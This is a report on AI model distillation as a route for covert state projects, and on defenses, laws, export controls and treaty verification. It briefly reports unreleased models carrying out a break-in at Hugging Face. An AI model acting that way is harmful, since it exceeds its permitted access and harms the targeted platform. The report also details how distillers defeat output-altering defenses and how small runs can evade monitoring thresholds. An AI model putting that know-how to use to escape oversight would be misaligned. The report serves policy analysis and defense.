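Keeping a model internal doesn't protect its weights either. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 says that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. A state that can no longer distill has more reason to try. An internal model may also do harm itself. Unreleased models carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and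 said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

A company that keeps its models internal can still develop new ones quickly. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies may cut back on outside releases for competitive reasons, because a model that can do AI research is worth more to them working on the next model than sold to rivals. The leading company could then extend its lead without anyone noticing. A declared project that restricted its best models to internal use might therefore stop a covert project from distilling them but speed up its own research. That would defeat the purpose of an agreement on the pace of development unless inspectors could see how the project used its models.

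### Secrecy against public oversight

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) argues against secrecy. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies at the time had a frontier capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expected this gap to grow. If an AGI project is secret, a few dozen people have to work out whether its systems are trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials decides which warnings to take seriously. He thinks they would probably get it wrong, and that even if they didn't, they would hold more power than anyone should.

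Kokotajlo, who later worked on Plan A, used to worry that openness would intensify the race and let whoever took the most risks win. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out through spying. He points out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

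He therefore wants companies to publish how capable their internal models are and explain why they consider them safe. He also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored API access to every model in internal use, which would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into checking them. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks companies and governments exaggerate how much harm this would do.

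A reader objected that the proposal could speed up rivals a lot by showing them which research directions work, helping them raise money, and letting them distill the models. The possibility that rivals could learn these things by spying anyway doesn't answer this objection, because other American companies and open-weight developers don't have Soviet-style intelligence services and would learn things they otherwise wouldn't. Another participant doubted that giving 10,000 researchers limited tokens would help competitors much, and thought the more important question was whether companies really spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. The first reader agreed that monitoring could work well if each researcher had a small allowance and people read about one transcript in a thousand.

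The size of the allowance greatly affects how fast a covert project could collect text. Suppose the project controls 100 of the 10,000 researchers. If each can draw a million tokens a month, it would need more than eight years to collect as much text as OpenThoughts 3 contains. If each can draw 100 million, which someone testing agents all day might well use, it would need one month. Serious safety research on agents probably needs the larger allowance, so here openness does conflict with preventing distillation. Close monitoring would have to catch what the allowance no longer prevents, and it is much more likely to succeed with 10,000 named researchers than with a million anonymous accounts.

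Most of what Kokotajlo wants published, such as test scores and arguments that a model is safe, contains almost nothing a student model could train on. Publishing it may still show competitors what is possible, but distillation isn't a reason for a company to withhold it. Stix and colleagues propose a narrower version, in which companies tell government agencies and cleared staff about each system's capabilities, test results and safeguards before using it internally. That would leak less, but it would leave judgment of the systems to the kind of small group that worries Kokotajlo.

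An agreement would have to require disclosure at least that broad, and the other governments would have to receive it too. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether an unreleased model came from a declared project or a covert one.

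## Altering outputs and tracing copies

A provider that keeps selling detailed answers can still alter them before sending them. Antidistillation methods change the text so that people can use it but a student model learns little from it. Watermarks leave the text useful for training but add a hidden pattern that the student model picks up, so the provider can later recognize it as a copy.

Most experiments so far use open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and test them on mathematics. The usual tests are GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

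### Antidistillation sampling

At most points in a reasoning trace, several next tokens would be acceptable. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the teacher's sampling to favor tokens that would make a student worse if it trained on them.

The provider doesn't know what the student looks like, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Training the proxy on every candidate token to see what happens would be far too slow. Instead, the provider makes a second copy of the proxy in advance and shifts its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. For each candidate token *k*, it then compares the probabilities that the two copies assign:

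Δ(k) = [ log p_worse(k) − log p_proxy(k) ] / ε

Here *ε* sets the size of the shift. If the worse copy likes a token more than the original does, then training on that token would push the proxy in the harmful direction. The teacher picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp( log q(k) / T + λΔ(k) )

where *q* is the teacher's own probability, *T* is the temperature and *λ* sets the strength of the defense.

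Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60 percent and "but" 40 percent, the temperature is 1, and *λ*Δ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "but". The probability of "but" rises to 64 percent. A nonsense word that started at 0.1 percent would stay below 0.2 percent with the same boost, so the text still reads normally. With a much larger *λ*, unlikely words start to displace likely ones.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. At a setting where the teacher still got 70 percent of the answers right, distillation made the student less accurate. Raising the temperature alone reduced the student's accuracy as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent.

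Measuring only the teacher's accuracy can miss a lot of damage to its text. In one sample, from a setting with 71 percent accuracy, the teacher begins its trace for a problem about a painter's sales by repeating the word "fiber" several times. It then writes that its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, a kind of message between computers, before solving the problem correctly. This would bother a customer who wants to follow the reasoning rather than just read the answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests should also measure whether the traces are fluent and usable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to limit the damage by changing only a few influential parts of each trace, which also makes the defense harder for a distiller to notice.

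False alarms don't arise in the usual sense, because the method as tested alters the answers of every customer, honest or not.

### Rewriting the finished trace

The provider can also let the teacher finish and have another model rewrite the reasoning. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, state the goal as two conditions:

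Acc(student, original traces) − Acc(student, rewritten traces) > δ

Acc(teacher) − Acc(teacher, rewritten) ≤ ε

Acc stands for accuracy. The student should lose a lot, at least *δ*, while the teacher loses almost nothing, at most *ε*.

Ma and colleagues' simplest method asks a language model to rewrite traces so that they keep their meaning but are bad for training. A better version searches for the best instruction to give the model. One model proposes several instructions, and the researchers train proxy students on the traces that each one produces. They score each instruction by how much accuracy the proxies lose, then use the scores to guide the next proposals. They also tried methods that adjust the text mathematically to hurt a proxy, but these were less effective and took more computation.

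With the best instruction, students scored below 20 percent on both GSM8K and MATH, up to 61.3 percent lower than when trained on the original traces. The teacher's scores improved by about 3 percent on GSM8K and 22 percent on MATH because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

That improvement probably wouldn't carry over to a frontier model. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, while the rewriting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion. The owner of a frontier model doesn't have a much stronger model to correct it, and a weaker one might introduce errors. The owner would also have to pay for a second model to process every trace.

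Like antidistillation sampling, rewriting every customer's traces requires no detector, so there are no false alarms. A provider that rewrote only suspicious customers' traces would need a detector to identify them.

### Style changes for suspected distillers

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, alter answers only for customers whom a detector has flagged. They let these customers keep paying for answers that make poor training data, because banned customers could open new accounts.

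The method changes the style of the reasoning through the teacher's activations, the internal numbers that a model computes for each token. The researchers collected ordinary and stylized answers to the same 200 problems, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that corresponds to the style. When a suspicious request arrives, the provider shifts the activations *x* along it:

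x′ = x + α‖x‖v

Here *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*, and *α* sets the strength of the shift. In the experiments, *α* ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. The shift is proportional to ‖*x*‖, so it doesn't get smaller relative to the activations as they grow.

The teacher writes in one of four styles: terse notes, a digression into an unrelated subject, a wrong approach that it then corrects, or dense jargon. A secret key helps select the style for each request, so a distiller doesn't see one consistent pattern. In the jargon style, the teacher responds to a simple question about how many diapers a father changes by writing about "the variational integral pertaining to Jordan's custodial burden", then gives the right answer, 5.

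Four students with 3 to 8 billion parameters lost roughly 6 to 12 percent of their accuracy on mathematics when the teacher mixed the styles. Digressions alone reduced one student's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 32 percent. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe the teacher's own loss of accuracy as minimal.

Changing the style of the outputs is also fast. On 20 problems, the teacher took 200 seconds without a defense, 236 with style changes and 719 with antidistillation sampling. With the paper's version of antidistillation sampling, 19 percent of responses had no final answer, compared with 1 percent with style changes.

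They did not test any detector, so nobody knows how many honest customers would get digressions and jargon by mistake. In the earlier example of a detector that is right 99 percent of the time, 91 percent of the flagged accounts were honest. Those customers would pay for deliberately worse explanations without being told. Anthropic angered researchers when it tried a hidden safeguard of this kind.

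The detector also has to catch most of a distiller's requests. Students did about as well as with no defense when the teacher altered half or fewer of the training answers, and did markedly worse only when it altered 75 percent or more. The two combined checks in the earlier example caught 79 percent of distillers' accounts, which is barely enough.

It's unclear how these methods would affect a large student. Ma and colleagues found that stronger students lost more from rewritten traces, while Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that smaller students lost more from style changes. A covert project would presumably train a far larger student than either team did.

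### Watermarks that survive in the student

A watermark doesn't make distillation any less useful. Its purpose is to provide evidence afterward.

One kind of watermark is statistical. Before the teacher writes each token, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list", a random half of the vocabulary. After "it might be a", for example, the list might contain "pencil" but not "candle". The teacher slightly favors tokens on the list. A reader wouldn't notice, but a student that trains on enough of this text acquires a faint preference for the same tokens.

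The usual method boosts all green tokens equally, which pushes the teacher toward some poor choices. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt antidistillation sampling to choose the boosts better. If *p*(*k*) is a proxy's probability for token *k*, and *L* is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens, the boost is proportional to

Δ(k) = p(k) × (1 − L) if k is green, and −p(k) × L if it isn't

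Tokens to which the proxy assigns a high probability get the largest changes, because a student is most likely to learn those. Improbable tokens hardly change, so the text stays more natural.

To test a suspected copy, the provider gives it *n* pieces of text and measures how much of the time it continues with a green token. If it never trained on the marked text, the expected share is one half. If the observed share *g* is higher, the chance that an unrelated model would score at least as high is no more than

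exp( −2n(g − 0.5)² )

With 1,000 pieces of text and a green share of 55 percent, this bound is 0.7 percent. If the share is only 52 percent, the bound is 45 percent, which is no evidence. With 10,000 pieces, though, a 52 percent share would be convincing, because the bound is 0.03 percent. A provider can therefore rely on a faint mark if it can query the student many times.

On GSM8K, at the same teacher accuracy, the new method reduced this bound from 0.09 to 0.01. Even at 0.01, a provider that tested a hundred unrelated models could expect up to one false accusation. Strong marks also lower the teacher's accuracy. In a test where only some of the student's data carried the mark, the teacher's accuracy was 52 percent with the new method and 47 percent with the old one. Ma and colleagues measured about 89 percent for the same teacher without a mark, on a slightly different version of the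 test. The mark also weakened as the marked share of the data fell, which is a problem for a provider that marks only suspicious traffic. The students lost little accuracy, especially when they had the same design as the proxy.

Ma and colleagues use another kind of watermark. Their rewriting model inserts an arbitrary association into 10 percent of the traces, such as "amber lighthouse" equals "forty-one" (an invented example). The provider later asks the suspected student about the first phrase and checks whether it produces the second. The teacher's accuracy was 91 percent with the watermark and 89 percent without it. The table shows how often the test detected students trained on the marked traces and how often it wrongly flagged students that weren't.

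| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 5 | False alarms with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Some older watermarks did far worse. One that replaces words with synonyms flagged nearly every copy, but it also flagged 76 to 100 percent of models that weren't copies. Ma and colleagues' false-alarm rates are much lower, but each comes from only 100 trials. Even zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

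Even a correct detection doesn't prove that a company queried the teacher, because its student could in principle have picked up the mark from chatbot conversations posted online or from another company's copy of the teacher.

### How the defenses hold up

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler ways of changing a teacher's answers. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter one. The table gives some of the results, in percent. The teacher's scores are for its changed answers, so they show the quality an honest customer would get.

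| Change to the answers | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Wrong answers in 30 percent of cases | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that did much harm to the student, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that a program already contains the reasoning behind it, so a student can learn from the code alone. The wrong answers mostly made the student slightly worse at conversation, but they gave the teacher's customers many more wrong solutions.

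The teacher's drop to 12.6 percent is puzzling, because deleting the reasoning from a finished response should not change the final answer. Commercial models hide their reasoning without any such loss. The drop may be due more to how the experiment extracted the answers than to hiding the reasoning. If many answers were damaged in the process, that could also explain part of the student's poor score.

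Jiang's measure may also make the defenses look weaker than they are. It divides the student's score under a defense by its score without one, but doesn't subtract the student's score before distillation. The student was already capable, so even a defense that blocked most of the learning might leave its score fairly high.

Jiang concludes that rewording an answer preserves its value for training as long as the answer stays correct and its meaning doesn't change. That seems to conflict with the large effects Ma and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that Jiang only told the rewording model to rephrase, while Ma and colleagues gave theirs instructions selected for how much they harmed student models. The resulting traces may keep the argument but lose the orderly steps that a student needs.

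Another problem is that researchers usually test a defense against a distiller that makes no effort to get around it. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose that every test specify how many requests the distiller can send, how many different questions it has, and what the API lets it do. They then repeated the test of antidistillation sampling under different assumptions, at settings where the teacher kept at least 70 percent accuracy.

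How well the defense worked depended on the assumptions about the distiller. It cut the student's accuracy by about 40 percent against the original passive distiller. A distiller who processed the collected text with some care recovered much of that loss without making extra requests. With more requests, or with an optional feature of some APIs, the loss shrank to a few percent in many cases.

A larger allowance is a realistic assumption. If the defense makes the teacher wrong more often, honest customers have to ask again, and the provider must let them. Distillers can then use the same allowance. Libon and colleagues found that, at the stronger settings, the number of requests an honest customer would need was enough for a distiller to recover nearly all of the loss.

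They also worry about a false sense of security, since companies already alter outputs and a provider or regulator that trusts an untested defense may neglect better ones. According to their paper, a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed a feature that inserts descriptions of nonexistent tools into some sessions, presumably to mislead a student model trained on the records.

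### After reinforcement learning

All of these tests measured the student right after it trained on the teacher's text. A serious developer would then train the student further with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the damage lasts after that step.

Researchers used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent. Right after distillation, the students of the altered teachers performed worse than a student of the unaltered one. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up. They also did better than a model trained only with reinforcement learning, so training on the altered text had still helped. The damage to students lasted only at the strongest setting, which made the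 teacher nearly useless to everyone.

Reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to build on. A defense therefore achieves little if the student model still learns the right approaches, even if it carries them out less reliably.

Javaheri and colleagues found something similar for reasoning summaries, which providers show instead of full traces. They tested summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, students trained on material based on the summaries did about as well as students trained on the full traces. The researchers told the companies about this before publishing.

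This makes it harder to interpret Anthropic's announcement, a month later, that with new safeguards distillers extract 90 to 99 percent fewer reasoning tokens. If the remaining text still contains the main ideas, student models may have lost a much smaller share of the benefit. But Anthropic already knew of these results and may have designed the safeguards with them in mind.

Javaheri and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only on students with at most 3 billion parameters, and only in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning may repair less in fields without such checks. They also didn't test trace rewriting, which, of the methods described here, had the largest effect on students.

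### What a covert project would have to fear

A covert project would do reinforcement learning anyway to try to surpass its teacher, so defenses whose effects disappear during that training would hardly slow it down. It could also afford to clean up the text first. Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge that a distiller willing to pay for this can undo much of the effect of their style changes.

Watermarks would matter even less while the project stayed hidden. Every test requires someone to query the student or examine its weights, and a covert project has no reason to let outsiders do either. If a whistleblower brought out a copy of the model or inspectors found the data center, a watermark could help show where the student's abilities came from. It could also reveal that a public open-weight model carries a declared project's abilities, which would warn that project of the leak.

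A defense may be useful even if it can be broken. Ngo and Chattopadhyay call theirs a low-cost deterrent that makes extracting and cleaning the data more expensive. This is a reasonable argument when the distiller is a company that distills because it is cheap, but a weaker one when it is a government. In the earlier cost example, the answers cost less than a million dollars. If a defense forced the project to buy twice as many, the extra cost would be trivial for a state that is hiding a data center.

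The extra requests might be more of a burden than the money, since each one gives the provider another chance to notice the project. Slowing distillation would achieve little. In the earlier model of a slow covert project, a larger transfer gap delayed the project far more than slower distillation did. A defense is therefore most useful if it leaves the student permanently weaker, and Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that the milder forms of antidistillation sampling don't do this.

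Refusing to answer is more robust than altering the answer, but it only makes sense in narrow fields, because a provider can't refuse to help with mathematics or programming in general. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5's refusal to help with certain cybersecurity requests defeated a rival's attempt to distill the model's hacking skills.

They think the more promising approach is to defend against whole batches of requests, since a single request rarely gives a distiller away. Suppose distillers make up one in a thousand customers, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from a distiller as from an honest customer. The odds that a customer is a distiller after *n* such requests are

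odds = (1 / 999) × 2ⁿ

After one request, the odds are about 1 to 500. After 10 they are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1. The odds would rise more slowly with real requests, which aren't independent evidence, because an honest customer who asks for one mathematical proof often asks for several more.

Batch defenses could also protect against distillers who use a model to grade their student's work, and against people who send many automated requests to search for jailbreaks. But according to Javaheri and colleagues, the public record suggests that providers mostly detect these patterns after the distiller already has the data. To stop a campaign in time, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together while they are still sending requests. That would be especially hard if a government had spread the accounts across many genuine companies.

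## Laws, export controls and international agreements

A company that catches a distiller can close its accounts, but only a government can freeze its money, cut off its chips or inspect its data center. As of December 2026, though, no US federal law deals specifically with distillation, so companies and prosecutors must rely on older laws that fit it imperfectly.

### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

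The simplest legal claim is breach of contract. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the campaigns they detected had broken their terms of service, as Toner told the Senate committee. But the contract is with whoever opened the account, often a reseller using a false name. The provider would have to prove who received the model's answers, then get a court to enforce a judgment against a company in China.

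Copyright law is poorly suited to preventing distillation because the answers in a distillation dataset come from a model, and a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work must have a human author. Media organizations and artists are also suing AI companies for training on their work without permission. If those companies sued a distiller, the distiller could repeat their arguments that such training is lawful.

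A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, a definition that hardly fits an answer sent to a paying customer. A trade secret claim is stronger if it covers many answers together. Toner suggests that distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret improperly if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank memo, makes a similar case for capabilities extracted in bulk, but acknowledges that this would be a novel reading of the law.

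Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, the president must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, trade-secret theft that seriously threatens national security or the economy. The government first used the law in February 2026.

Hacking law may be a better fit. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* points to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorized access to computers, because the distillers used fraudulent credentials to get around restrictions. But American prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to trial, and these laws would do little to deter a government running its own covert project.

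### Sharing information with competitors

Companies could find distillers sooner by comparing evidence, but competition law makes them cautious. Toner reports that they already share some information under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but that their legal departments advise them to limit what they share. The act shields competitors from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026.

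Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that courts would probably allow companies to share narrow security information, such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks. But a court would have to judge each arrangement separately, so cautious lawyers slow the sharing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement that reassured companies about sharing cybersecurity information, and a similar statement could cover distillation.

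Such a statement would probably not protect companies that agreed to refuse the same customer, since a joint refusal looks more like a cartel. It is legally safer for companies to share evidence and decide separately whether to refuse the customer.

### What the White House and the agencies have done

On April 23, 2026, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on the distillation of American models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the distillation campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He committed the government to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, and developing best practices with them. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable.

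Only the last commitment could directly harm a distiller, and it doesn't require the government to act. A writer for the law and security site Lawfare compared the plan to the measures that had failed to stop Chinese intellectual property theft for 20 years. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and sent a formal message to Beijing.

Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as defenses improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is plausible for a company that needs new answers for each generation of models. But better defenses would not weaken a student model that a covert project had already trained.

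In June, a presidential memorandum told defense and intelligence officials to work with willing companies on protecting frontier models from theft and copying, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended mitigations, which are also voluntary. According to the advisory, distillers send requests through providers' own APIs, cloud companies, aggregators that hide information about the user, and a Chinese gray market of proxies called "transfer stations". When a provider blocks one route, the distillers' software automatically switches to another, so a provider that watches only its own API would miss much of the traffic. Distillers also check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures.

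By mid-October, the US government had not put any company on its export blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

### The bills in Congress

The main bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign entities behind distillation campaigns and the networks that supply their accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers and update its findings annually for three years. The Commerce Department would decide whether to add them to the Entity List, and the president could block their property but wouldn't have to. Just Security describes this discretion as leverage, because the president could hold off on blocking a company's property if it stopped distilling.

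The investigation might be as useful as the penalties, because the government would have to assess how much distillation contributes to each company's development, which outsiders can't measure. American intelligence agencies might be able to obtain internal records that the companies would never publish.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the bill in April, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. House leaders released the text of the defense bill on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures in the text but mentions none on distillation. The text is more than 4,000 pages long, so the article may have left one out. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

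In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST, the American standards agency, write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Harrigan's reasons are similar to the concern about covert projects. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports his worry that rivals might deliberately stay 6 to 12 months behind, copy American models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, and accelerate once American companies falter. He gave no evidence that China has such a plan.

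A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China also recommends penalties for illicit extraction, but it focuses more on the resulting models. Both chairmen warn that companies can download a Chinese model, adapt it and rename it, which makes it hard to trace and remove.

### China's position

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July 2026, according to Reuters, and the Commerce Ministry did so again in September. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that China's embassy in Washington called the White House's April claims "pure slander".

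This legal argument has some merit because distillation is lawful, American companies use it constantly, and breaking a company's terms of service is normally a private dispute. The argument is much weaker as a defense of using false identities.

China would probably reject an agreement that banned distillation itself, since Beijing promotes the technique. It seems more likely to accept rules against false identities and undeclared resellers, because they would protect Chinese providers too. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its own most advanced models. If so, China may come to share the American interest in keeping distillers out.

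### What each tool can reach

A distiller needs both access to a teacher model and the chips to train and improve the student. Unlike a covert project, a company also needs customers for the result.

| Tool | What it limits | Effect on a company that sells abroad | Effect on a covert state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over terms of service | Access | Small, if it operates from China | Very small, unless the case exposes it |
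| Sanctions on resellers | Access | Fewer and more expensive routes | Similar, unless it has its own front companies |
| Entity List | Chips and other American technology | Moderate to large | Small, since the list needs a name |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | Chips | Large, if it relies on them | Small, if its chips are hidden at home |
| Blocking sanctions | Money and sales | Large | Small |
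| Bans on government use of its models | Sales | Moderate | None |

The ratings are judgments, and nobody has tested most of these tools against distillation. The closest thing to a test is the case of Z.AI (Zhipu), which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. The American agencies accuse it of distilling American models on a large scale after it was listed. In September, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The listing may have slowed Z.AI, but it didn't end its access to American models or keep it from building strong ones.

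Listed companies can also work through new subsidiaries, which some have set up within weeks. A Commerce Department rule extends restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but the department suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Blocking sanctions would put much more pressure on a company with foreign customers. They could disrupt its payments, hosting and licensing, so it might decide distillation wasn't worth the risk. They would also hurt American companies that have built products on its models, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths. *The Case for Imposing Costs* therefore proposes escalating in stages, with clear conditions for easing the pressure. It also proposes exempting talks on AI safety, because governments would need them to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development.

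A covert project has no foreign customers, so sanctions could not cost it any. Someone would also have to find the project before the United States could sanction it, and by then its hidden data center would be a more serious violation than its distillation. Sanctions on other companies could still affect it indirectly. If they deterred a company from distilling Claude and releasing the resulting weights, a covert project would have one fewer model to distill from.

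### Why chip controls still matter

Chip controls can't do much to stop a distillation run, which needs few chips, but they can slow the research that follows it.

In the earlier model of two projects, suppose that chip controls halve the covert project's computing power and, as Gan assumes, that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed. The covert project's own research then slows by about 30 percent. In the fast case, it overtakes the declared project after 7.7 years instead of 3.5. In the slow case with a ceiling at level 2, it reaches level 3 after about 26 years instead of 19.5. In both cases, the project distills as quickly as before but uses what it gains more slowly.

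The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on AI chips. In January 2026, the government began considering Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. In November, it tightened the rules on data centers outside China, where Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that exporters must look into who owns or controls their customers. They also need new licenses to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A person familiar with Z.AI's plans told The Business Times that the new rules could delay the company's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

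The defense bill would go further. According to a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licenses for remote access to AI chips. It would also make businesses track their chips to prevent smuggling. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections to an earlier plan to put such measures in the bill.

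These measures would have little immediate effect on a covert project that had already hidden enough chips. But tracking could make it harder to hide more chips, and an agreement would need much of the same information about where chips are.

### How limits on training would apply to distillation

The most detailed public draft of an agreement to halt frontier development is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require governments to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance. The limit would be lower, at 10²³ operations, for further training of an existing model, which includes distilling into an open-weight base model. Any cluster of more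 than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility.

The table applies these limits to a student with 30 billion active parameters, using the assumptions of the earlier cost example.

| Teacher text | Operations | Treatment under the draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens, about the size of OpenThoughts 3 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | No report | 3 days |
| 32 billion, as in the cost example | 5.8 × 10²¹ | No report | 10 days |
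| 400 billion | 7.2 × 10²² | Report | 130 days |
| 720 billion, the highest estimate for the Alibaba campaign | 1.3 × 10²³ | Banned | 234 days |

A useful distillation run could therefore stay below the reporting threshold and finish in days on a cluster too small to require monitoring. A pre-training run of 10²⁴ operations would take the same cluster about five years. A much larger student would use more computation and might not fit on 16 chips, so the limits would still constrain a project trying to copy a frontier model as fully as possible.

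The draft's limits apply to computation, but a strong teacher lets a student gain more ability from each operation. An agreement could partly correct for this by counting the teacher's computation too. The European Union's AI Act already counts the computation used to generate synthetic data as part of a model's training computation. In Thinking Machines' example, generating the answers took more than twice as much computation as training on them. At that ratio, counting both would raise the 32-billion-token run to about 1.9 × 10²² operations, enough to require a report.

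Counting the computation used to train the teacher would make the limit too broad. Almost every student of a frontier model would exceed it, including small models that only summarize documents or answer customers' questions.

MIRI's draft would also ban research that moves toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban might cover research on new distillation methods, because they let small, hard-to-detect runs produce more capable models. But a distiller can use methods that are already public, so the ban would limit distillation itself less than what the distiller could invent afterward.

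The draft preserves access to existing AI, so covert projects could still distill from it, but it would no longer improve. The later governments sign, the more capable that AI will be.

### What inspectors could see

A cluster of 16 H100s would be very hard to find. By the earlier estimate, it would draw about 21 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars. Satellite images and electricity records would help little, so investigators would need a whistleblower, an intercepted message or a record of who bought the chips.

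Inspectors could detect distillation more easily in a declared data center than in an undeclared one, but they would need to do more than count chips and measure power use. Training on Claude's answers involves the same calculations as training on answers by human experts, so inspectors would need to see the training data to tell the two apart. They could rerun a sample of the training to check that the developer had shown them the right data, and look for watermarks in the text. Neither check would identify unmarked text from another developer's model that the developer had disguised as its own.

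Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting distillation at the declared project's data centers, where the teacher runs. Those data centers would already be under inspection, and the covert project's questions have to pass through them. The covert project's further training after distillation may also be easier to detect. For the small student in the Qwen3 comparison, reinforcement learning would take 16 similar chips about 47 days. Improving a much larger student would take many more chips, and a bigger cluster is harder to hide.

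### Terms an agreement could include

Limits on training alone would leave distillation largely unregulated. An agreement could also set rules for companies that deploy models. The table separates terms others have proposed from inferences about what an agreement would need.

| Possible term | Origin |
|---|---|
| A shared ceiling on the capability of deployed models | Proposal in the AI Futures Project's Plan A |
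| Minimum standards for access and monitoring, including at cloud companies and aggregators | IAPS proposes these for the United States; applying them internationally is an inference |
| Cooperation with other countries on detecting distillation | Proposal in H.R. 8283, for allies and partners |
| A lower ceiling for open-weight models than for models behind an API | Inference |
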